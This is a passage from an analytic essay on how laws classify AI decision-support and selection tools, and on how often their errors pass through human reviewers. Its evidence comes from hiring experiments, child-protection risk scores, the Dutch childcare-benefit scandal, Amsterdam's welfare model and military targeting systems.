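Colorado's law could still help the applicant whose letter went missing. Because the score is covered, the office would have to tell her within 30 days of the refusal what role the tool played. She could then ask for a human review, which the office must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not simply default to the system's output. Someone who reviewed her case properly would open the medical file and might well find the letter. This supports the view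 that rules on the final decision can catch earlier errors. But if the office used only the summarising tool, the exclusion would probably leave her without the right to a human review.

California's Civil Rights Council uses even wider wording for employment. Its regulations, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or facilitates a human one. This breadth is easier to justify because the regulations mainly apply existing discrimination law to such tools and require employers to keep records. Colorado similarly reduced the duties attached to its test when it dropped the 2024 law's requirements for risk management and impact assessments. If a wide test triggered the AI Act's full high-risk duties, many more companies would have reason to dispute whether they were covered.

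### Graduated influence

A law can also vary its duties with how much a system influences a decision. Colorado's older privacy law does this for profiling by distinguishing solely automated, human-reviewed and human-involved processing. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a business must let people opt out of the first two but can refuse requests to opt out of the third.

Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, proposes a more detailed test for recommender systems that profile people, under the AI Act. Because profiling rules out the exemptions in Article 6(3), a university tool that suggests courses could end up in the same tier as one that filters job applications. Nannini wants courts to assess "graduated influence" by looking at four factors:

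- decisional weight, or whether the output merely informs a choice or effectively makes it
- reversibility, or how easily someone can undo the result
- transparency, or whether people can understand and correct the system's picture of them
- user agency, or whether they can override it or find alternatives

High risk on several factors would create a presumption that the system is high-risk, while low risk on most of them could support an exemption. Low risk on one factor could partly offset high risk on another, and each factor's weight would depend on the setting. The course recommender rates fairly low on risk because students can consult the full catalogue and change courses. The hiring filter rates high because it decides which applications a person sees, and rejected applicants can neither override it nor recover the lost opportunity.

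The proposal has a problem as an interpretation of the Act, because the rule on profiling applies regardless of a system's actual influence. Nannini therefore also suggests reading "profiling" more narrowly, so that it might not cover a system that follows preferences a user has stated, but accepts that only new legislation would settle the matter. For upstream systems, the test makes sense only if agency and transparency refer to the person affected, as they do in Nannini's hiring example, rather than to the system's user. An applicant can't ignore the shortlisting tool, even though the recruiter using it can.

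A graduated influence test could cover the summarising tool that Colorado's exclusion lets escape. When the official reads only the summary, it carries great weight, and the applicant can't see or correct what it left out. But a graded test is less predictable than a list. Nannini acknowledges that identical systems might get different ratings, and hopes this would encourage companies to give users more control. That is little help to a vendor that must classify its product before the first sale. Under the AI Act's list, the shortlisting tool is high-risk whoever buys it. New York's experience also suggests that companies will use discretion to conclude that a law doesn't apply to them.

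Lists aren't fully predictable either, as the sorting tool's uncertain position in the EU shows. The federal memo's approach seems a better compromise because it presumes that listed uses are high-impact and requires an agency to give written reasons for an exception. A regulator could use the four factors to judge those reasons without making every vendor apply them from scratch.

### What the tests can reach

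Most of these laws apply only when a system processes an identifiable person's data or someone makes a decision about such a person. They don't cover a tool that suggests which molecule to test, because nobody uses its output to make a decision about an individual. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover producing a training dataset either, though other parts of the regulation may apply to personal data in it. Colorado's law also excludes developers who use their systems only for research and not for consequential decisions. The federal memo isn't limited to personal data, but it governs only what federal agencies do with AI. An influence test doesn't need these limits, and the US Food and Drug Administration has proposed one for AI models used in drug applications.

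The result of a legal test can depend on how the recruiter uses the software, even when the software stays the same. The table compares the recruiter who reads only the top 50 applications with one who reads all 1,000 and gives the ranking the same weight as two other criteria. It assumes that each law applies to the employer, which would have to be an agency for the federal memo to apply.

| Test | Recruiter reads only the top 50 | Recruiter reads all 1,000 and gives the ranking a third of the weight |
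|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Probably covered, since nobody considers 950 applicants | Probably not covered, unless a low rank nearly always leads to rejection |
| California privacy rules | Covered for the 950 unread applications | Not covered if the recruiter understands the ranking, analyses it with other relevant information and can depart from it |
| New York City | Covered, since the ranking alone excludes 950 people | Not covered, unless the ranking overrules other conclusions |
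| US federal memo | Presumed high-impact | Presumed high-impact, but the agency could argue that the ranking is not a principal basis |
| Colorado | Covered | Probably covered, since a third of the weight is more than trivial and the definition names ranking |
| California civil rights rules | Covered | Covered |
| Graduated influence, proposed by Nannini | High risk | Uncertain, since the ranking has less weight but rejected applicants still have little control |

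## How much of an AI error passes through a human decision-maker

Legal tests of influence turn on how heavily a decision depends on a system's output, but none of the laws described so far requires anyone to find out how often a wrong output leads to a wrong decision. The transmission rate measures this. It is the rise in the probability of a wrong decision when the AI output is wrong rather than right:

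transmission rate = P(wrong decision given wrong output) − P(wrong decision given right output)

Suppose the official in the benefits office wrongly refuses half of the deserving applicants whose summaries leave out something decisive. Suppose also that she would have refused 10% of the same applicants with a perfect summary, perhaps because she misread a rule or doubted the doctor. The transmission rate is then 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. The rate is 1 if a wrong output always produces a wrong decision and a right output never does. It is 0 if the tool's errors make no difference, either because officials catch them or because nobody reads the output. It can be negative if an absurd summary prompts the official to read the whole file.

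The two probabilities have to describe the same cases. Files that confuse a summarising tool, such as those full of handwritten notes, probably confuse officials too. An analyst who compared decisions on well-summarised and badly summarised files would therefore blame the tool for some errors caused by the difficulty of the files. The cleanest method is to give officials the same files with either a complete or a defective summary, chosen at random, but doing that with live claims would mean deliberately misleading officials about real people.

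A high transmission rate, like high expected harm, doesn't show that a tool has made matters worse. Suppose officials decide 20% of cases wrongly when they work alone, 5% when the tool is right and 50% when it is wrong. The transmission rate is the difference between the last two, 0.45, but a third of that comes from the tool cutting officials' errors from 20% to 5% when it is right. Here the tool reduces wrong decisions overall as long as it is wrong less than a third of the time.

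### From a rate to a number of harmful decisions

The earlier estimate of 150 wrong refusals a year in the benefits office already included a transmission rate, the 40%. The same calculation works for any tool:

harmful decisions = cases × error rate × transmission rate × chance that later checks miss the error

The table applies this to two invented tools. The "preparatory" tool is in a low tier because it only prepares files for a decision, while the "high-risk" tool scores applicants.

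| | "Preparatory" tool | "High-risk" tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 5% |
| Transmission rate | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance that later checks miss the error | 50% | 80% |
| Harmful decisions a year | 3,000 | 360 |

A case that goes through the high-risk tool is 12 times as likely to end in a harmful decision as one that goes through the preparatory tool. But the preparatory tool handles a hundred times as many cases, so it leads to more than eight times as many harmful decisions. Its transmission rate would have to fall from 0.3 to below 0.04 for it to lead to fewer than the high-risk tool.

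The right comparison depends on what the tiers are for. An applicant cares about her own chance of a harmful decision, and by that standard the tiers rank these two tools correctly. A regulator with a fixed inspection budget has more reason to care about the total number of harmful decisions. The numbers are invented, so they show that a low-tier tool could do more harm in total than a high-tier one, but not how often that happens.

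The formula also leaves out severity. If the preparatory tool's errors delay people's cases by a fortnight and the high-risk tool's errors make people lose their homes, the high-risk tool's 360 harmful decisions may well be worse than the preparatory tool's 3,000. The totals would be equally bad if each of the high-risk tool's harms were a little over eight times as serious.

Multiplying average rates can underestimate harm, because a supervisor tends to miss the same errors as the official she checks. Suppose half of the preparatory tool's 20,000 errors are conspicuous, with a transmission rate of 0.1, and half are subtle, with a rate of 0.5. Later checks miss 10% of the conspicuous errors and 90% of the subtle ones. The average transmission rate is still 0.3 and the average miss rate is still 50%, but the tool now causes 4,600 harmful decisions instead of 3,000. An office can avoid this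 underestimate by testing its later checks only on errors that have already got past an official. Errors can also cluster on particular people. A tool that mishandles one rare disease might produce the same total as a tool that errs at random, but it would fail the same patients every time they applied.

Finally, the formula describes a single pass through the pipeline and leaves out feedback. This year's refusals may become training data for next year's tool, and officials may check the tool's output less as they get used to it.

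### An experiment with biased hiring advice

Researchers can control an AI's errors more easily in an experiment than in a working office. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 shortlisting decisions by 528 people recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. The jobs came from 16 occupations, eight with high pay and status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight with low pay and status, such as usher.

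Two of the five candidates were White, and two were from one other racial group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Names and club memberships indicated their race. Separate raters had judged these four candidates' work histories to be of similar quality. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the AI never recommended that person. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

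Participants first chose without AI advice, then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar CVs. Severely biased recommendations favoured every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates and how likely participants were to choose a White majority.

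| AI advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
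| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. Participants resisted severe bias slightly, but reversing it still changed the probability of a White majority by 81 percentage points for high-status jobs and 71 for low-status ones.

These figures don't measure how often people pass on an AI's errors, because the four main candidates were about equally good. No choice among them was wrong, and nothing in the CVs contradicted the AI. The AI never recommended an unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have followed such advice. They were also choosing among fictional people under a tight time limit, and would never have to work with anyone they picked.

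The result is still worrying for shortlisting tools, because real recruiters often choose between candidates who are about equally good. Each recommendation may be defensible, so a recruiter who checks them one at a time has nothing to correct. The discrimination appears only when someone counts the choices over many vacancies, so human review of each recommendation is probably the wrong way to catch it.

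### Child-protection workers and faulty scores

Evidence from real workplaces is more favorable to human decision-makers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a tool that turns public records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

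Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have given, using 11,802 reports on which workers had a real choice.

Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. For these errors, the transmission rate looks close to zero. The workers also seem to have picked the right families. In the same band of scores, the agency later provided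 services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they were somewhat more sceptical of the false labels but still followed most of them. At lower scores, there was no such clear sign that they corrected inflated scores.

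The 57% isn't a transmission rate either, because workers would have investigated many of these families anyway. Workers investigated about 45% of cases overall, so if the falsely labelled cases were otherwise typical, the label raised the investigation rate by about 12 percentage points. This estimate is rough because those cases may not have been typical, and a family just below the threshold may have needed a visit regardless.

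*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton et al., 2022) studied the same tool, and an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng et al., 2022) repeated the calculations after the county supplied better data. The tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap had been 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so hardly any of the tool's much larger disparity reached the decisions.

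The new data also made the tool look slightly less accurate than the workers who used it. It had originally looked more accurate, so Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. In a paper accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and co-authors found that the tool had reduced racial disparities both in screening and in removals of children from their homes.

The strongest recent field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, revised February 2026) studied teams of child-protection workers who could see a similar score for some families but not for others. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That reduction falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the improvement in a broader index of harm meets it.

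The Colorado teams achieved this without investigating high-scoring children more often than before. They moved investigations towards children who were in danger for reasons the score didn't capture. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to who was in the household and what had recently changed.

Grimon and Mills randomised access to the tool, not errors in its scores, so their trial shows that the tool helped overall but not what happened when its scores were wrong. A tool can prevent many injuries and still lead a team to miss a child who needed a visit. The trial also shows why influence is hard to measure. The score changed what the teams discussed, so an analyst who looked only at how often they followed it would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

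### What raises and lowers transmission

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other evidence was a key reason Allegheny's workers caught so many errors. The workers heard the allegation itself and could open the records, which still contained the correct family history even when the score did not reflect it. The benefits official who reads only a summary and a score has nothing to check them against. This is probably the most important difference for upstream systems, since many of them exist so that people don't have to look at the original material. Access to other evidence also doesn't help if the tool keeps a case from reaching a reviewer.

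Experience may matter almost as much. Allegheny's workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Nobody knows whether workers who trained with a score would be as good at noticing a wrong one. If they wouldn't, the share of errors that passes through could rise over the years even if the software didn't change, and a study from the first months of a tool's use would underestimate it.

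Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review links time pressure and complex tasks to more automation bias, and social accountability to less. The four-minute limit in the hiring experiment fits this pattern. The Colorado trial fits it less well, because the benefits there came almost entirely from complex cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But those teams had about five members, who had to agree unanimously, and their training included examples of when not to go by the score. Complexity may be less of a problem for people who have the time and colleagues to deal with it.

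Workplace rules also affect how easy it is to disagree. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that organisational pressures and incentives shaped how far child-welfare workers relied on a tool. A rule like Allegheny's, which requires a supervisor's approval to depart from some scores but not to follow them, would be expected to let more errors through. Workers still left about a third of the "mandatory" cases uninvestigated, so the rule evidently didn't stop them from disagreeing.

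How much of an error passes through also depends on its direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders but discounted mistakenly harsh ones. Allegheny's workers corrected low scores better than high ones. A single transmission rate for a tool can hide such differences, and the less visible kind of error may be the one that does the damage.

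People who repeatedly see a tool make the same mistake rely on it less, which lowers the transmission rate, but they also ignore it when it is right. Telling staff to distrust the tool therefore can't solve the problem alone. Explanations are also an uncertain remedy. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the tool's inputs might have helped Allegheny's workers spot the fault sooner, or might have led them to trust the display and stop opening the records.

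All this field evidence comes from child-protection agencies in two US states, where workers could compare the scores with other information. It refutes the claim that people simply do what an AI suggests, but it doesn't provide a number that a regulator could apply to benefit claims or hiring.

### The FDA's matrix of influence and consequence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a way to rate a model's influence without measuring a transmission rate. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but it excludes drug discovery. It rates "model risk" by the model's influence relative to other evidence and the consequence of a wrong decision, which are nearly the same two factors used in *AI and Human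 Oversight*.

A company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role, including what other evidence it will use. It then rates the two factors separately and combines them. The higher the resulting risk, the more evidence the company should provide that the model can be trusted.

The draft's first example is a clinical trial of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict who is at low risk, so that those people can go home. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high. The model alone determines who stays, and someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

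In the second example, a manufacturer uses an AI camera system to check the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A badly filled vial could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch. The draft says this makes the model's influence low, which brings the model risk down to medium.

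This matrix handles upstream systems better than a tier based on proximate use. The draft gives its highest rating to predicting a reaction from lab values, which sounds like routine analysis, because of what follows from the prediction. The matrix also includes severity, which the formula omits. However, the rating doesn't depend on how many cases a model handles, so a model that checks a thousand vials gets the same rating as one that checks a hundred million.

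The vial example also shows that a real check can reduce influence for some errors but not others. Suppose a batch contains 10,000 vials and the manufacturer measures 50. If a faulty nozzle has underfilled a fifth of the batch and the camera system misses it, the sample will almost certainly reveal the problem. If only 1% of the vials are underfilled, the sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. The camera system is almost the only check on scattered errors, which are the main reason to inspect every vial. The draft's low rating is reasonable for a fault that affects much of a batch, but less so for one that affects a few vials.

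Still, this is a better check than many upstream systems get. The manufacturer measures the vial directly instead of reviewing the camera's result, so the two methods are unlikely to fail for the same reason. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be an official reading a sample of complete medical files without first looking at the summaries.

The FDA has not finalised the guidance, which would only make recommendations even in its final form. The agency still listed it as a draft on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* in June 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

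### Who measures influence

Under the FDA's draft, the company describes the model's role and proposes a risk rating, and the agency encourages it to discuss both early. This means someone with the power to object may see the reasoning, which is an improvement on New York City's hiring law, where employers in practice decide privately whether a tool outweighs everything else. But the company and the agency are both judging a planned procedure. If the company says that a doctor will review each prediction, nobody yet knows whether she will have time to do it properly.

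A stated human check reduces an AI's influence only if the person can detect errors and acts on them. Participants in the hiring experiment had full authority to ignore the AI, but their choices still followed it closely. *AI and Human Oversight* quotes a stronger claim from Green, who argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight policies expect of them, and that such policies therefore legitimize faulty tools. Allegheny's workers are a counterexample to the general claim. Green's warning applies better to an office that requires a person's signature but gives that person no evidence beyond the AI's output.

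People's own accounts of how much a tool influences them are unreliable. In the hiring experiment, some participants said the AI's recommendations had not been important. Their choices differed from those they made without AI by only 4% on average when the severe bias matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it ran against them. They may have recognised and discounted the stereotypical bias but missed the unfamiliar one. A recruiter who sincerely told an auditor that the ranking barely affected her could be wrong in the same way.

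Counting how often people overrule a tool is better, but an override rate can mislead too. Suppose officials in two offices reject a tenth of all summaries and reread the files. In the first office, the summaries they reject are mostly defective, while in the second they choose more or less at random. The override rates are identical, but the transmission rate is much lower in the first office. To see this difference, an auditor needs to know which outputs were wrong. The researchers in Allegheny knew only because of an accident and the county's willingness to disclose it.

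An office could get closer to a real measurement by giving officials files from closed cases, randomly assigning each file an accurate or deliberately defective summary, and comparing the decisions. This would harm no applicants and would match the definition of the transmission rate almost exactly. Officials who knew they were being tested would probably read more carefully than usual, so the result would be a lower bound unless the office mixed the test files into ordinary work. Only the office could run this test, because the result depends on its officials, their workload and whether they can open the file.

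## Systems that select which people or cases are examined

The child-protection workers in Allegheny County could catch a faulty score because they had the family's case in front of them. A selection tool determines which cases reviewers see, so they can reject a case it should not have selected but have no chance to correct the error when it wrongly leaves one out.

Suppose a training scheme has room for everyone who qualifies, and two groups of applicants each contain 100 qualified people. A tool forwards 90 of them from the first group and 60 from the second to a reviewer who never makes a mistake. She accepts them all, and would reject any unqualified people the tool also forwarded. The tool's transmission rate is therefore 0 for people it wrongly forwards and 1 for qualified people it leaves out. An auditor who checked only the files the reviewer had read would find every decision correct.

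One remedy is to read a random sample of the rejected files. A tenth of them would contain, on average, one qualified person from the first group and four from the second. That proves little about a single intake, but over ten intakes the totals would be about 10 and 40, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The drawback is that this review takes up some of the time the tool was bought to save.

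People select badly too: a recruiter with 1,000 CVs and one afternoon will also leave good applicants unread.

### Selection for investigation

In fraud enforcement, the harm falls on the people the tool selects. An inspector can clear an innocent claimant, but by then she may have waited weeks for money or had an official visit her home.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 50,000 claimants each have a fraud rate of 2%. A tool sends inspectors 1,000 files from the first group and 3,000 from the second, and within each group it picks no better than chance. The inspectors find 20 frauds in the first group and 60 in the second. They accuse nobody falsely, but they investigate 2,940 honest people in the second group and only 980 in the first.

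Those findings then train the next model, and the result depends on how its developer treats unchecked files. If the developer counts them as honest, the fraud rate appears to be 0.04% in the first group and 0.12% in the second. The new model learns that the second group is three times as risky and sends inspectors even more of that group's files, so they find more fraud there. If the developer uses only the checked files, both rates are 2%, and the data give the model no basis for treating the groups differently.

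In practice, inspectors may look harder at one group's files, or record a missing signature as fraud, and then even the fraud rates among checked files will be misleading. Random checks are the surest protection. Checking 500 random files from each group would find about ten frauds per group, but it would also mean investigating about 980 honest people just to measure fraud rates, and a city might reasonably refuse.

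### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff would check by hand. The model, described in the Dutch data protection authority's 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, compared new and changed applications with past correct and incorrect ones and gave each a score from 0 to 1. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. Every month staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications, but they could not see what had produced the scores. Not being Dutch raised an applicant's score, though not enough by itself to make it high.

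A high score could delay payment, and staff usually asked the parent for more documents. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff could label a parent a fraudster over even a small mistake, and a missing signature was enough for the tax office to reclaim everything it had paid. Some families lost their homes. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

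Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which is doubtful given how few applications the algorithm sent to staff. At 100 a month, staff would have received roughly 7,000 applications between 2013 and 2018, but 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021. The tax office also ran separate investigations of childcare organisations, in which officials sometimes searched for applicants by nationality, and its rules for recovering benefits were harsh however a case had been selected. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to discriminatory practices like the model. The scandal is a clear case of discriminatory selection, but weaker evidence that a selection tool can cause harm on this scale.

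The evidence for a feedback loop is also mixed. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop", and the arithmetic above shows how one could arise. But the tax office dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, whereas a runaway loop should have made it look more predictive. Other indicators may have taken over its role. The tax office kept no records of training before March 2016, so nobody can reconstruct the early years.

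No AI risk tier existed then, but data protection law already applied. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the nationality indicator discriminatory, and also unlawful because the tax office could have used less intrusive data. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million. This supports the view that existing law can deal with upstream systems, but enforcement was slow. In July 2017 the tax office told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The head of its benefits department did not concede until April 2019 that its answers had been wrong or incomplete. An individual parent had little hope of discovering this when the employee handling her file didn't know either.

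### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications go to investigators. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of the city's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Its model used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age, and staff could trace how each characteristic affected a score.

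The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
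| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the second row and against Dutch applicants in the third. Both results are correct, because the model flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often. The city chose to equalise the share wrongly flagged, reasoning that this measures who bears the burden of needless investigations. Its developers reweighted the training data until the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities nearly disappeared.

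The improvement didn't last. In a pilot from June to August 2023, covering nearly 1,600 applications, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved them.

The model flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A higher threshold could have fixed this part of the failure. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance because each group had so few applications.

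The accounts disagree about the human role in screening. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If it did, the pilot cannot show whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, before the AI Act was in force, and went back to caseworkers. While developing the model, it had learned that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so stopping the model didn't remove the bias. But the city did find the model's faults early, by watching live cases after tests on old ones had missed them. A council of welfare recipients had objected for another reason. Its members thought it disproportionate to score everyone when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent,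 and testing for bias can't resolve that objection.

### Selection for care and work

A tool can also select the wrong people even when its predictions are accurate. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted health costs and used them as a measure of need. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, so their scores were too low.

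The researchers estimated that this bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. Correcting it would have raised their share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm identified the highest-scoring patients automatically and referred a wider group to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. But the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias, and nobody asked them about patients whose scores were too low for a referral.

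*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that these figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so they are not national estimates. No general US law placed such a tool in a risk tier in 2019. The tool would probably have passed a test of how well it predicted costs, because the fault lay in choosing costs as the thing to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer version. A regulator could have found the problem by asking what the score represented, without reviewing any doctor's decisions.

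CV screening raises a similar problem. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) added names associated with Black or white men or women to 554 CVs. Three language models ranked the CVs against 571 job descriptions, and only the top 10% for each job advanced. Across the models and nine occupations, CVs with white-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests, and those with Black-associated names in 8.6%. CVs with white men's names did better than those with Black men's names in every test.

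These percentages are shares of tests and don't measure the size of the gaps. The study was also a simulation, and real employers may use other tools or look further down the list. But a recruiter who received only that top tenth could not choose anyone the model had ranked lower, whereas participants in the hiring experiment saw every candidate.

### Targets that a person must approve

Armed forces use AI to propose targets for people to approve, and the usual definitions of autonomous weapons exclude these systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. If an officer approves each strike, the system that suggested it counts only as decision support.

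*"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, a 2024 article by the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, is the most detailed public account of such a system. It draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers and reports that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

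The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts, a person approved each target, but they differ on what that approval involved. Outsiders can't tell which account is accurate without records of individual strikes.

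The US military also emphasises human checks. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in the Middle East and that a person checked every step involving AI.

Approval by an officer could work better here than in hiring, because the officer sees the person the system has wrongly selected and can reject the selection. But she needs time and independent evidence to do so. An officer with twenty seconds and no independent evidence would be in a worse position than the participants in the hiring experiment, who had four minutes and still largely followed the AI.

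The laws of war already regulate the final decision to attack by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, whether a person or a machine suggested it. This duty sets no minimum time for checking a target or maximum error rate for a tool, so an officer who approved hundreds of proposals might sincerely believe that she had met it. In its 2024 report *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, the ICRC discusses decision support separately from autonomous weapons and warns against relying on it too heavily.

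A UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to develop international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion among governments, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have yet to decide whether they will be legally binding. The rules will not cover systems that propose targets for a person to approve unless the drafters adopt a wider definition of autonomous weapons than the ICRC's.

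### Which of these uses would be high-risk in the EU

The EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet, but the European Commission's draft guidelines indicate how it would classify most of these uses.

| Use | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Dutch childcare-benefit model and Smart Check | High-risk, because a flag can delay or block an essential public benefit |
| Choosing patients for extra care | High-risk if a public authority, or someone acting for it, uses the scores to decide who gets care; otherwise probably not, unless the product route applies |
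| Shortlisting job applicants or searching the web for candidates | High-risk |
| Ranking emergency calls or patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Choosing tax returns for checks that are not punitive | Probably not high-risk |
| Proposing military targets | Outside the Act if the use is exclusively military |

Selection tools are among the upstream systems that the EU's tiers handle best. The EU's high-risk list covers many targeted job advertisements, because they determine who hears about a vacancy. It also covers a system that warns an emergency call-taker about a life-threatening call still waiting in the queue, even though the call-taker decides what to do.

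It is less certain whether the rules cover systems used in health care. The draft leaves out systems that only identify people who need preventive care, as long as their output doesn't affect access to it. A programme with limited places can hardly meet that condition. But if a private hospital chose patients on its own behalf, the entry on public services wouldn't apply, even though a low score could do the same harm.

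The gap is clearer in tax. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) discusses a report that more than 50 of the Dutch tax office's algorithms, some of which it uses to check returns, were unlawful. The tax office called this exaggerated, because the regulator had only questioned whether the algorithms complied with the GDPR. If such tools stay out of the high-risk tier, people who face an unfair tax check will depend mainly on data protection law, as parents did in the childcare-benefit case.

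### When many organisations share one tool

Classifying each system separately does not show how many organisations rely on it. Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to the same five employers, and each employer's tool wrongly rejects 20% of them, for a total of 10,000 wrong rejections. If the tools make mistakes independently, only about three people are rejected by all five employers (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If the employers all use the same tool with the same settings, 2,000 people are rejected by all five. A regulator that only counts wrong rejections would find the same expected harm in both cases, even though being rejected by all five employers may keep a person out of an occupation, not just one job.

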